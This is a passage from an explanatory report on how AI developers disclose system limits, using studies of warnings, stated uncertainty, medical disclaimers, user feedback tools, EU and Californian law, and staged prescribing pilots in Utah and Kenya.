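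The setting may also have discouraged delegation. For every decision, participants had to find one good system among nine bad ones, which could make anyone wary of the good one. Each correct answer earned only a small bonus, so some people may have preferred to do the task themselves. The best way to check would be to test full information in a market where most systems were good, which the researchers didn't do.

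Real buyers have a harder task in most respects. The participants knew how often a bad system carried a high label, and the researchers guaranteed that rate. The labels also appeared beside the choice, whereas a buyer may have to find the same figure in a 30,000-word system card. But real bad products are seldom as bad as those in the experiment. On a question with two possible answers, a system that is right 15 per cent of the time does far worse than a coin toss, so avoiding it brought an unusually large benefit.

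### Shorter documents and more downloads

*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) tested whether people can use a short card summarising an AI system's purpose, benefits, risks and safeguards better than a full impact assessment report. The researchers designed the card with the help of 12 people in focus groups. They then asked 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the US public to write an email supporting or opposing a proposed system, using either the card or the report. In all three groups, those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails.

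This is good evidence that a developer should put a short summary in front of a long report. Simplifying the language may not be enough, though. Winecoff and Bogen describe a study in which many non-technical practitioners couldn't identify a model's basic purpose from its documentation. The email test also measured how well people argued, not whether they reached the right decision, so someone could write an excellent email in support of a dangerous product.

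Evidence from real downloads is even harder to interpret. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. A cautious buyer needs the last two most. The researchers then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Adding the cards was moderately correlated with an increase in weekly downloads.

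More downloads could mean that the cards helped people find a suitable model, or that a detailed card made a model look more trustworthy than it was. The count may also include people who downloaded a model, read about its limits and decided not to use it. A useful card might even reduce downloads by warning people away from an unsuitable model.

### Better choices and less harm

The market experiment measured how well participants chose by counting correct answers, and it penalised every error equally. In real life, missing a skin cancer is usually much worse than sending a healthy person for another examination, so an accuracy label can lead buyers to choose the more dangerous product. In the earlier mushroom example, a forager who relied on such a label would choose version A, which was more accurate than version B but missed half of the deadly mushrooms.

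Better information may also fail to protect the people at risk when someone else chooses the tool. An employer that wants to save staff time may carefully read the documents for several recruitment tools and choose the one that saves the most, even if it rejects more of the qualified applicants from one group.

A buyer who chooses the safest product can still use it badly. A foraging club might choose the right mushroom identification app after reading its model card, but its members probably won't read the card before eating the mushrooms they find.

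Researchers could test more of this sequence by extending the Hugging Face experiment. They could add a clear statement of limits to a random half of several hundred poorly documented models, then check what people build with the models in both halves. If fewer developers used the documented models for unsuitable purposes, the statements would have changed behaviour. To find out whether fewer people were harmed, the researchers would have to follow the finished products and count injuries, wrongful rejections and other harms among everyone affected.

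## Telling users about limits inside the product

Few foragers will read a mushroom app's model card, but all of them will look at its answer, so the developer can put information about limits on the same screen. The developer has to guard against two opposite mistakes. Over-reliance means following an AI system's answer when it is wrong, for example by eating a mushroom that the app has misnamed. Under-reliance means rejecting an answer when it is right, for example by throwing away a good chanterelle or, much worse, ignoring a correct warning about a death cap. A message that makes people doubt every answer may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

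### The options

| Option | In the mushroom app | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the user is dealing with AI | "You are chatting with an AI system" | Gives no idea how often the system is wrong |
| Standing warning | "This app can make mistakes", under every answer | The same words accompany right and wrong answers |
| Uncertainty stated in the answer | "I'm not sure, but this looks like a field mushroom" | May be missing from confident errors |
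| Highlighted doubtful words | The species name appears in red | Users may not know what the colour means |
| Sources | Links to a field guide | Users have to open and understand them |
| Delay or prompt to think first | The user names the mushroom before seeing the app's answer | Takes time, and may annoy people |

A developer can quickly add a notice or a standing warning. Stating uncertainty and highlighting doubtful words are harder to do well, because they require estimating how likely the answer is to be wrong, and language models have often been overconfident.

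### When a warning reduces correct answers

Suppose an AI system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and users who reject its answer get the question right half the time. Without a warning, users follow 90 per cent of both its right and its wrong answers. With a warning, they follow 75 per cent of the right answers and 60 per cent of the wrong ones.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 72 | 60 |
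| Wrong answers followed | 18 | 12 |
| Answers rejected | 10 | 28 |
| Correct after rejecting the answer | 5 | 14 |
| Total correct | 77 | 74 |

The warning cuts over-reliance by a third, and users get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they give three fewer correct answers. The warning leads users to make 18 decisions themselves instead of relying on the AI system, which was right on 12 of them. It would raise the number of correct answers only if users were right on more than two-thirds of those decisions.

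The warning is therefore worth having if users can turn to a reliable source, such as a mycologist. If users behave the same way, the warning also raises the total when the AI system is right on fewer than about 67 questions.

Even with the original figures, the warning may be worthwhile because some errors do more harm than others. It prevents 6 cases of following a wrong answer but adds 9 mistakes that users make on their own, so it reduces total harm if following a wrong answer is more than one and a half times as harmful as a user's own mistake. The warning is clearly worth having for foragers, who usually just go without the mushroom when they reject an answer, but probably not in a pub quiz app.

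### Standing warnings

The evidence that general warnings work is weak. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures tested. In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how often medical students took its advice on diagnoses.

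The review separates doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. All 18 studies looked at reliance, but only six looked at checking and two at doubt. So when a warning fails, researchers often can't tell whether people ignored it, believed it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got a somewhat better result. They recruited 400 people online and asked each to answer two hard logic questions from the US law-school admission test and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice generated with GPT-4o, then answered again. The researchers made about half of the advice on the logic questions wrong. They randomly assigned each participant to see plain advice, the same advice with a reminder to verify it, the advice with doubtful words highlighted,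 or an argument that left out the final answer.

This table covers the logic questions, in cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

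A ratio of 1 would mean that people followed right and wrong advice equally often. Only the reminder raised the ratio significantly (p = 0.04). It is the simplest of the three versions, so the result would be useful to developers if it held up. But the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, and with three versions and two tasks, there would be roughly a one in four chance of getting at least one significant result by luck. None of the versions significantly improved the ratio on the jars, or participants' final scores on either task.

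Participants were also poor judges of their own decisions. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or wrongly rejected advice than after they made the right choice. A warning that tells people to trust their instincts would therefore be a bad idea.

A similar reminder had a promising but uncertain effect in a real course. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues studied 199 students at a Canadian university in spring 2024. The students answered a question about databases, then could revise their answers with the help of a GPT-4 tutor, whose explanations were poor. Marks fell by an average of 0.05 out of 1 among students whose tutor ended its messages with a reminder to check, compared with 0.14 among the others (p = 0.06). Some students did not want to do any checking, and one wanted a guarantee that any mistakes in an exam would count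 against the tutor.

Both experiments were short. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may see the same sentence hundreds of times and stop noticing it, as people do with frequent false alarms.

### Warning about particular weaknesses

More specific warnings seem to work better. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which short descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task.

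The earlier example shows why this can work. Suppose the developer shows the warning on only 25 of the 100 answers, and these include 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Users treat those 25 as they treated every answer under the general warning, and follow 90 per cent of the rest. On average they follow 13.5 wrong answers, almost as few as the 12 under the general warning. But they get 78.5 questions right in total, more than under either other arrangement.

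A developer needs some way to choose those 25 answers, but it doesn't have to rely on the model's estimate of its confidence. For example, the mushroom app could show the warning whenever the base of the stem is out of view. Developers could also use graded warnings, such as the coloured alerts in the Kenyan clinical assistant.

### Doubt stated in the answer

An AI system can also express doubt in the answer itself. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most would not be able to answer from memory. Everyone could use the internet. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the questions. In one of these groups, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", and in another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear,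 but". The researchers chose at random which answers began this way, so the phrases did not indicate which answers were wrong.

| What participants saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers without stated doubt | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| "It's not clear" on half of them | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
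| "I'm not sure" on half of them | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

The first-person phrase reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9 to 74.8 per cent and raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. People did not do noticeably worse when the AI was right. The impersonal phrase had a smaller effect, which could have been chance.

Expressing doubt helped even though it was done at random, probably because "I'm not sure" made people more careful with the whole system. When the AI was wrong but expressed no doubt, people in the first-person group still got 43.6 per cent of answers right, compared with 32.8 per cent in the impersonal group and 33.0 per cent among people who never saw any doubt. This comparison was exploratory, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, stated doubt can work partly as a general warning that people notice.

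The people without AI answers scored highest, but only because this AI was wrong half the time. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate system, plain AI answers would beat having no AI once the system was right about 75 per cent of the time. With first-person doubt, the break-even point would be about 58 per cent, so stating doubt can make a mediocre system useful, though a more accurate system would still be better.

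Expressing doubt in the first person may also make the product less popular. People who saw first-person doubt were less willing to use the system again than people who saw no doubt (2.91 against 3.25 on a five-point scale). A developer that judges versions by user approval might remove the expression of doubt for the same reason that it might reject a less flattering model.

### Highlighted words and delays

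The highlighting that Bo and colleagues tested was based on the probability the model gave each word as it wrote. Words below about 37 per cent appeared in red, and those between about 37 and 61 per cent in pink. This probability is a poor guide to truth. If "big" and "large" would fit a sentence equally well, each gets a lower probability, so the app may highlight whichever one it uses. A wrong species name can have a high probability and stay unmarked.

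Participants rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than the plain version, although the advice itself was the same. They followed less of the wrong advice, but apparently less of the right advice too. For a system that is right on 80 of 100 questions, the changes in the table would mean that users follow about 11 fewer right answers and 4 fewer wrong ones. The drop in following right advice was not statistically significant, so the true loss of right answers may be smaller.

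When advice leaves out the final answer, people have to work through the advice to reach it. In the jar-estimation task, this nearly doubled the relative time participants spent on the advice. The share who moved their estimate towards harmful advice fell from 85 to 57 per cent, but the share who moved towards helpful advice also fell, from 91 to 67 per cent. Some people probably decided finishing the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

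Everyone in this experiment had to answer alone before seeing the advice, which is another way of making people think first. Because no group skipped this step, the experiment can't show how much it helped. Bo and colleagues cite earlier research in which people engaged more in the decision when delays were added or direct recommendations were removed. A developer could use such measures only in dangerous cases. The mushroom app might name a harmless bracket fungus immediately, but prompt the user to look for a sac at the base of the stem before naming anything that resembles a death cap.

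### Sources and the decision to check

Blanchard and colleagues found that links to sources tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources should help because they make checking easier, whereas an explanation can make an answer feel complete without giving the reader any new way to test it.

People check sources less often than they report. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants who saw AI answers said they relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64 to 72 per cent of questions, but they clicked on a link for only 31 to 35 per cent. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source.

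In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, a chatbot that was initially right on three of them, and a button that opened a web search. With the participants' consent, a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. 82 people opened at least one non-AI source for every question, and 63 never opened one. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked. People who trusted chatbots in general checked less.

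This is a problem for any message that relies on users to decide when to check, because those most likely to follow a wrong answer may be the least likely to look for a second opinion. The chatbot's own links also accounted for only 1 per cent of the non-AI pages that participants opened.

Opening more web pages did not predict more correct answers either. The researchers wrote most of the questions around facts on which online sources conflict, so checking may work better for ordinary questions. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they chose to do so and may have differed from other participants in other ways.

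Yazan and colleagues also tested the chatbot's tone by randomly giving some participants a warm version with emojis and enthusiastic phrases. These participants had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer as those who used the neutral version, although the effect on accuracy was not statistically clear. Only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining how they decided what to trust. A company that puts a careful warning under an answer could therefore undo some of its effect by opening the answer cheerfully.

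In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions* (2026), Yu, Chen and colleagues showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot's answers about travel and sleep. Half of them also saw source labels and a short message suggesting that they check the answer. The experiment measured stated intentions, which are weaker evidence than clicks. The average intention to verify was 4.72 on a seven-point scale for those who saw the labels and message, compared with 4.41 for the others. Both groups reported about the same intention to rely on the answer.

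The researchers also let participants open a panel of source information. Of those who saw the labels and message, 42 per cent opened it, compared with 27 per cent of the rest. But 30 per cent of the first group had been to college, compared with 14 per cent of the second. After the researchers adjusted for education and other differences, the first group's odds of opening the panel were 1.76 times those of the second (95 per cent confidence interval 0.95 to 3.27), so the labels and message may have had no effect.

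Even a clear increase would have shown only that more people tapped on a panel. The panel held a brief, neutral text, and the chatbot's answers contained no deliberate errors to catch. The labels were placeholders such as "authoritative source A", which is acceptable in an experiment. In a real product, such a label would suggest that a source exists without letting the user check it.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

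*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that medical disclaimers appeared in 26.3 per cent of AI models' answers to health questions in 2022 and 0.97 per cent in 2025. The study, led by Roxana Daneshjou of Stanford, tested 18 models from five companies with 500 questions based on those that patients ask online. It also tested models that could interpret images on 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin photographs. Morton reports in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* that disclaimers in responses to these images fell from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025.

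The starting figure for health questions is less reliable than it looks because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its answers about mental health raised the average sharply. The model added disclaimers to 80.7 per cent of those answers but to only 0.3 per cent of its answers about drug safety and interactions. Without the mental health questions, the 2022 average would have been about 13 per cent, which is still far above 1 per cent.

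The definition was also strict, requiring a disclaimer to state explicitly that the model is not a licensed professional and that its answer does not replace medical advice. An answer that only told someone with chest pain to call an ambulance would not have counted, though it might be more useful.

Other counts are much higher. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of back pain, found disclaimers in 221 of 300 answers. They appeared in 82.8 per cent of answers to text questions but only 28 per cent of answers to tasks that included an image. ChatGPT 5 Plus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 Expert gave none on the image tasks. But *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, which tested older models on children's hip X-rays, found disclaimers in 60 to 97 per cent of answers. The models, questions and definitions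 all differed, so the decline that Daneshjou's team found may not apply to every kind of medical question.

Whether the decline has hurt anyone is a separate matter. Disclaimers are most useful if they appear mainly on risky answers, but *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, which used ten invented eye emergencies, found almost no linear relationship between how often DeepSeek R1 gave a disclaimer and how often its answers were potentially harmful. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* found that models did adapt their disclaimers and advice to see a doctor to the urgency of the case, but that it was unclear whether this protects patients.

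Daneshjou's team wants every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the question is. The case for adapting disclaimers is stronger than the case for putting one in every answer, because if every answer has a disclaimer, its presence doesn't help users identify the dangerous answers.

### Legal duties to notify users

The broadest legal duty in Europe is to tell users that they are dealing with AI, which is also the least informative message. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know this, unless it is obvious. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the Digital Omnibus amendment did not postpone it. Article 50 also covers the labelling of deepfakes and other AI-generated content, but it does not require a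 chatbot to state how often it is wrong.

The Act goes further for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a listed high-risk system to help make decisions about people, such as job applicants, to tell those people that it is using the system. Both duties follow the postponed timetable for high-risk systems, which begins on 2 December 2027.

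California has narrower rules that already apply. Since 1 January 2025, one law, AB 3030, has required clinics and doctors' offices to add a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a person to AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information. They can omit both if a licensed professional has reviewed the message. Another law, SB 243, has covered companion chatbots since 1 January 2026. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If they know a user is a child, they must also remind the child at least every three hours of continuous use that the chatbot is not human and that it is time to take a break.

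AB 3030 does not cover someone at home who asks a general chatbot about a rash. Morton reports that Daneshjou's team found no consistent, enforceable rule across jurisdictions requiring disclaimers in AI medical answers.

A warning may not protect the company that displays it, either. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on the site. Decisions like this give companies a financial reason to correct their chatbots' answers as well as warn customers about them.

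## Collecting user reports after launch and acting on them

A company can correct a wrong answer only if it finds out about the mistake. Suppose the mushroom app tells a forager that a poisonous species is edible, and she recognises the error. She has to find a way to report it, pick a category and perhaps explain the problem in a sentence. Somebody at the company then has to find her report among thousands of others, pass it to someone who can change the app, get the fault corrected and tell her what happened. The report can get lost at any of these steps, even if many people use the feedback button.

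Frik and colleagues worked with the online marketplace eBay to study the part of this process that users see. They inspected 40 mostly popular products with generative AI features, such as chatbots, search summaries and shopping assistants. In March 2025, eight of them, including Yelp's assistant and one of eBay's own features, had no tool for giving feedback on the AI. Next, 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each rated three of 12 feedback tools on 11 criteria, such as how easy the tool was to find. Overall, the tools in chatbots did not rate better or worse than those in shopping features.

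The researchers then built a clickable prototype and watched 13 eBay users try it. Each user imagined a problem with an AI feature, such as an offensive or inaccurate answer, and thought aloud while showing how they would report it.

### Why serious complaints bypassed the thumbs

Participants readily used the thumbs-down icon for an unhelpful answer. But some of those who had to report something potentially harmful, or a technical fault, didn't use it, especially if they thought it only registered a vote and didn't lead to a form. They looked in menus for a way to report the problem or contact customer support, or wanted to tell the chatbot itself. People may well feel that a thumbs-down is not enough to report a serious danger, such as nearly eating a death cap.

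The alternatives also had problems. When the researchers put a flag beside the thumbs, some participants couldn't tell how it differed from a thumbs-down. A text link was easier to miss, and one participant said a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray". Some existing products had a separate route for legal complaints, but it usually took more steps and involved far too much text.

Some tools were also hard to find because they appeared only when the user hovered over an answer or held a finger on it. A few products accepted feedback on their website but not on a phone. That would be a serious fault in a mushroom app, which people mostly use on a phone in the woods.

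### Missing categories

When products gave users a list of problems to choose from, the list always included problems with answer quality, such as accuracy or tone. It only sometimes included harm, bias or offensive content, and some products put those options in a submenu. Frik and colleagues found that many companies had only slightly adapted a general form for rating satisfaction or reporting bugs, which probably explains why the lists covered harm less consistently. Users who don't see an option for harm may not realise that the company wants to hear about it. The company may then take the lack of such reports as a sign that its product is safe.

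Users also have to understand the options. Participants mostly took "unsafe" to mean physical danger, not online threats such as harassment, and some weren't sure how "stereotyping or bias" could apply to eBay. Those who chose the options for bias or harm also tended to choose "offensive or inappropriate". The researchers therefore recommend two combined options, "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful".

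These options may suit a marketplace, but a mushroom app that used them would mix complaints about rude answers with reports of poisoning. The app needs its own option, such as "This could make someone ill". The researchers allow teams to adapt the list to their product, and most participants who saw an adapted list found it more relevant.

### The recommended design

| Part of the tool | Recommendation | Reason |
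|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Visible thumbs just below the answer, labelled "Share feedback", and a separate "Report a problem" option in a menu | Everyone noticed thumbs in that position, but people with serious complaints may look elsewhere |
| Categories | Six to eight options, with "Other" last; users can pick several | One answer can have several faults |
| Harm and bias | Keep these options even if few people use them | Rare reports can still be important |
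| Free text | A medium-sized, optional box | Users can explain what a category leaves out |
| Sending | Accept a vote without details, and let users withdraw it for a few seconds | People who think they must give details may leave without voting |
| Afterwards | Thank the user, link to help, and explain who will see the report | Some users doubt that anybody reads feedback |

Most of the tools the researchers reviewed did not explain what happens to a report or what data the company collects with it. Users who think a complaint could involve the police, for example, might not send one.

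The guidelines advise companies not to promise a personal response, which is sensible for thousands of complaints about dull answers. But as soon as a forager selects the option to report a possible poisoning, the app should tell her to call a poison centre if anyone has eaten the mushroom, and ask whether the team may contact her.

The study covered only free products available in English, and all the raters and test users came from eBay. Participants worked from imagined problems, so they weren't frightened or in a hurry. With only 13 test users, the researchers could easily have missed rare difficulties. eBay funded the research, employs two of the four authors, edited the manuscript to protect confidential information and plans to use a version of the prototype. However, the other two authors ran the user tests without eBay staff.

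Participants said that a tool made specifically for AI features made them more confident that eBay would act on feedback. But nobody used the prototype to report a real fault, so the study doesn't show whether the design would lead to more reports of harm or more repairs.

### Finding 20 reports among 10,000

Even with a well-designed form, reports of harm can be hard to find among other complaints. Suppose people have a million conversations with the mushroom app, and 1,000 of them contain a harmful answer. Users report 2 per cent of those, which gives 20 reports. They also give a thumbs-down to 1 per cent of the other 999,000 conversations because the answer was slow, vague or unwelcome. The team receives 10,010 reports, of which only about one in 500 concerns harm. An employee who reads 200 a day will need about 50 working days to read them all.

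Better categories would help a lot. Suppose 12 of the 20 people who report harm select "This could make someone ill", and 1 per cent of the people reporting other problems select it by mistake. The team then has about 112 urgent reports, which one person can read in a day. About one in nine of them describes a harmful conversation. But the team still learns of only 12 harmful conversations out of 1,000, because most users never report them.

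To find more, the team has to look at conversations that nobody has reported. It could read a random sample, or a sample of the riskiest questions, such as those about species with a poisonous lookalike. Suppose 50,000 conversations concern such species and 800 of them are harmful. The team could also run an automatic check on every conversation. Suppose it catches 70 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. For the table, suppose too that reviewers recognise every harmful answer they read.

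| What the team reads | Conversations to read | Harmful ones found |
|---|---|---|
| Every report | 10,010 | 20 |
| Reports marked as dangerous | 112 | 12 |
| Random sample | 2,000 | about 2 |
| Random sample of risky questions | 2,000 | about 32 |
| Everything the automatic check flags | 5,695 | 700 |

The random sample of all conversations yields the fewest harmful ones, but it is the only one of these methods that gives an unbiased estimate of how common they are. If the team finds two in 2,000, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 120 to 3,600 per million. The estimate is very imprecise, but it shows that the 20 reports reflect only a small part of the problem.

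The automatic check finds by far the most problems, but it can miss dangers its designers didn't think of, which a single user report can reveal. If three foragers complain about the same mushroom, the team can search all its conversations for that species and add it to the check. A free-text box is worth keeping because no list of categories will include a fault that nobody expected.

Reading conversations that users did not report intrudes on their privacy. Even in the user tests, where participants chose to send a complaint, one was displeased that the company would receive a record of the session. A team can reduce the intrusion by removing names and limiting who may read the samples.

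The number of reports is also a poor measure of whether the app is getting safer. If the team makes the report button easier to find, reports may double while the number of harmful answers stays the same. Reports may fall because users have given up on complaining.

### From a report to a repair

Once someone has found the forager's report, it needs to reach a person who can act on it. A customer support agent usually can't stop the app from naming a species. The mushroom team could put a mycologist on call who can switch off answers about a species immediately, while engineers look for the cause. This is only a temporary repair, since foragers will then get no help with that species. A lasting repair may require new photographs and retraining the model.

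The team should keep some of the reported photographs out of training and use them to test the new version. Training directly on users' votes is riskier, because users also vote for agreeable answers. After the repair, the team can tell the forager what it changed and ask her to try again.

A delay in sorting user reports can do more harm than a poorly designed report button. Suppose a new fault causes 10 harmful answers a day and users report 2 per cent of them. The first report arrives after five days on average. If it then waits three weeks for someone to read it, and the repair takes another week, the fault lasts 33 days and causes 330 harmful answers. Doubling the reporting rate with a better button would bring the first report forward by two and a half days and prevent 25 of those answers, while reading urgent reports within a day would prevent 200.

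### Releasing in stages

User reports usually arrive after something has gone wrong, so a developer should also limit how many people a new system can affect at first. The developer can first run the system in shadow mode, recording its output without showing it to users, and then release it to small groups and reduce human checks as evidence accumulates.

Utah is using a staged release for an app that prescribes acne treatments. The pilot, run by the company Nolla Health, started in October 2026 and lasts a year. Adults with mild or moderate acne can get a prescription for a cream or other topical treatment without visiting a doctor. The system uses photographs of the face and structured medical information, and can choose only from treatments approved in advance. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A physician approves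 every prescription for the first 100 patients before they receive it. In the second stage, with 500 patients, the AI system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily after they are issued. After that, a physician reviews only a weekly sample.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, before the checks can be reduced, physicians must agree with at least 95 per cent of the system's decisions, and the system must not miss a single "hard stop", a rule that blocks treatment for people such as minors and pregnant women. The hard-stop requirement is needed because an agreement rate counts a small dispute about a cream's strength the same as a prescription that should never have been written.

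The state describes somewhat different checks from the ASCO account. It says that two independent physicians approve every prescription in the first stage, later reviews are weekly, and monthly long-term audits cover at least 10 per cent of prescriptions.

### What 100 safe patients can show

Even if none of the first 100 patients is harmed, the true rate of harm could be about 3 per cent. At that rate, the chance of seeing no harm in 100 patients is 0.97^100, or just under 5 per cent. If none of 500 patients is harmed, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.6 per cent. As with testers of a prototype, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of people.

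| Patients with no harm seen | Rate of harm still compatible with the result (95% limit) | Patients harmed at that rate if 50,000 use the app |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |

The true rate may be far lower, and creams for mild acne are a sensible place to start because serious harm is unlikely. But 500 patients are only enough to find fairly common problems. The calculation also assumes that someone would notice the harm. A physician who reviews a prescription doesn't see the rash that appears two weeks later, so the pilot still depends on patients to report it.

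The first 100 patients provide even less evidence about the AI system alone, because the physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches anyone. The state will learn more from how often physicians changed the system's decision, and why. ASCO AI in Oncology reports Nolla's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations in real cases. That could still mean up to 20 disagreements among 500 patients, and readers can't tell from the figure how many were dangerous. If the clinicians saw the recommendation before deciding for themselves, over-reliance on it could also have raised the agreement rate.

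Checking only a sample makes rare errors easy to miss. If 5 of 1,000 prescriptions are harmful and a physician reviews a random 10 per cent, the sample has only about a 41 per cent chance of including any of the five (1 − 0.9^5).

Utah has other safeguards for the cases that sampling misses. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any time. Nolla must report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. Nolla must also include user complaints in its regular reports. Under the signed contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla can't use its terms of service to avoid liability for medical harm caused by the system's output, which gives the company a financial reason to take complaints seriously.

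### Earlier lessons from Utah

Utah had already tried a staged release with Doctronic, whose AI system renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system's decisions generally matched those of physicians in its first five months. But the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, so the state started an independent review.

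Utah's medical board recommended suspending the programme immediately. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician reviewing every refill. That is a reasonable defence of the first phase, but it doesn't settle when the checks can safely be reduced.

The state has since tightened that part of the agreement. Originally, the system could move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines needs 250 prescriptions, and the state still has to approve the move. This is a clear improvement. If one group accounted for 4 per cent of prescriptions, the old rule would have let it advance after about 10 cases, and 10 cases without harm are compatible with a harm rate as high as 26 per cent. With 250 cases without harm, the upper limit is 1.2 per cent. The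 state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list that Doctronic's system may renew.

### Monitoring required by law

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring. They must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life, and use it to check that the system still complies with the Act. A provider that only waits for complaints would therefore not meet this requirement. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks, and the provider must include its monitoring plan in the system's technical file.

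Some of the data has to come from the organisations that use the system. A company that makes recruitment software, for example, can't see which rejected applicants were well qualified unless employers tell it. Article 26 therefore requires these organisations to monitor the system and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets deadlines for providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. Providers generally have 15 days after learning of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct it, disable it or take it off the market.

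These duties follow the postponed timetable for high-risk systems. Providers are left to work out how to collect reports from users. Frik and colleagues say that feedback tools could help companies meet monitoring requirements, but they found no official standard for designing these tools.

### How quickly reports lead to fixes

Little public evidence exists on how long companies take to act on reports. Collections of AI incidents rely heavily on news coverage, which usually shows when a problem became public. Measuring the delay also requires knowing when the company received the first report and when it corrected the fault, and often only the company has those dates. Even Utah's fairly open account of the Doctronic changes leaves out when they were made and what prompted them.

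OpenAI began withdrawing the April 2025 ChatGPT update within days of its release, but that problem was unusually easy to fix because huge numbers of people were using the same faulty model and the company had an earlier version ready to restore. A fault that affects only a small group, such as Polish-speaking foragers, could last much longer and might never appear in the news.

Companies could publish how long they typically take to fix a serious fault after it is first reported, along with the number of reports still open. The second figure is important because an average based only on completed fixes leaves out unfixed faults. The incident reports required by Article 73 could eventually give European authorities some of the dates needed to calculate these times.

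## Testing whether harm fell: a clinical assistant in Kenya

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has published an unusually full account of how it found and fixed faults in its AI system, AI Consult. The system reads the notes clinicians type during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. Most of its users are clinical officers, who train for three years, spend a fourth as interns, and then diagnose and prescribe without a doctor.

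Two randomised studies have tested the assistant. The first relied mainly on measures of how clinicians worked (process measures), such as the share of visits with a diagnostic error. The second used a measure of what happened to patients (an outcome measure), the share whose treatment failed. Errors fell in the first study, but the second did not establish that fewer patients were harmed.

### Advice on request

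AI Consult began in February 2024 as a button in the clinics' electronic medical record. A clinician who wanted advice clicked it and chose a type of answer, and OpenAI's GPT-4o commented on the notes. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4 to 47 per cent of visits over eight months. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, put use at about 60 per cent.

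Interviews by Obong'o and colleagues suggested why so many visits went unchecked. Some clinicians used the button only for complex cases and skipped it when they felt sure of themselves. This saved time, but any mistakes they made while feeling sure would also go unchecked.

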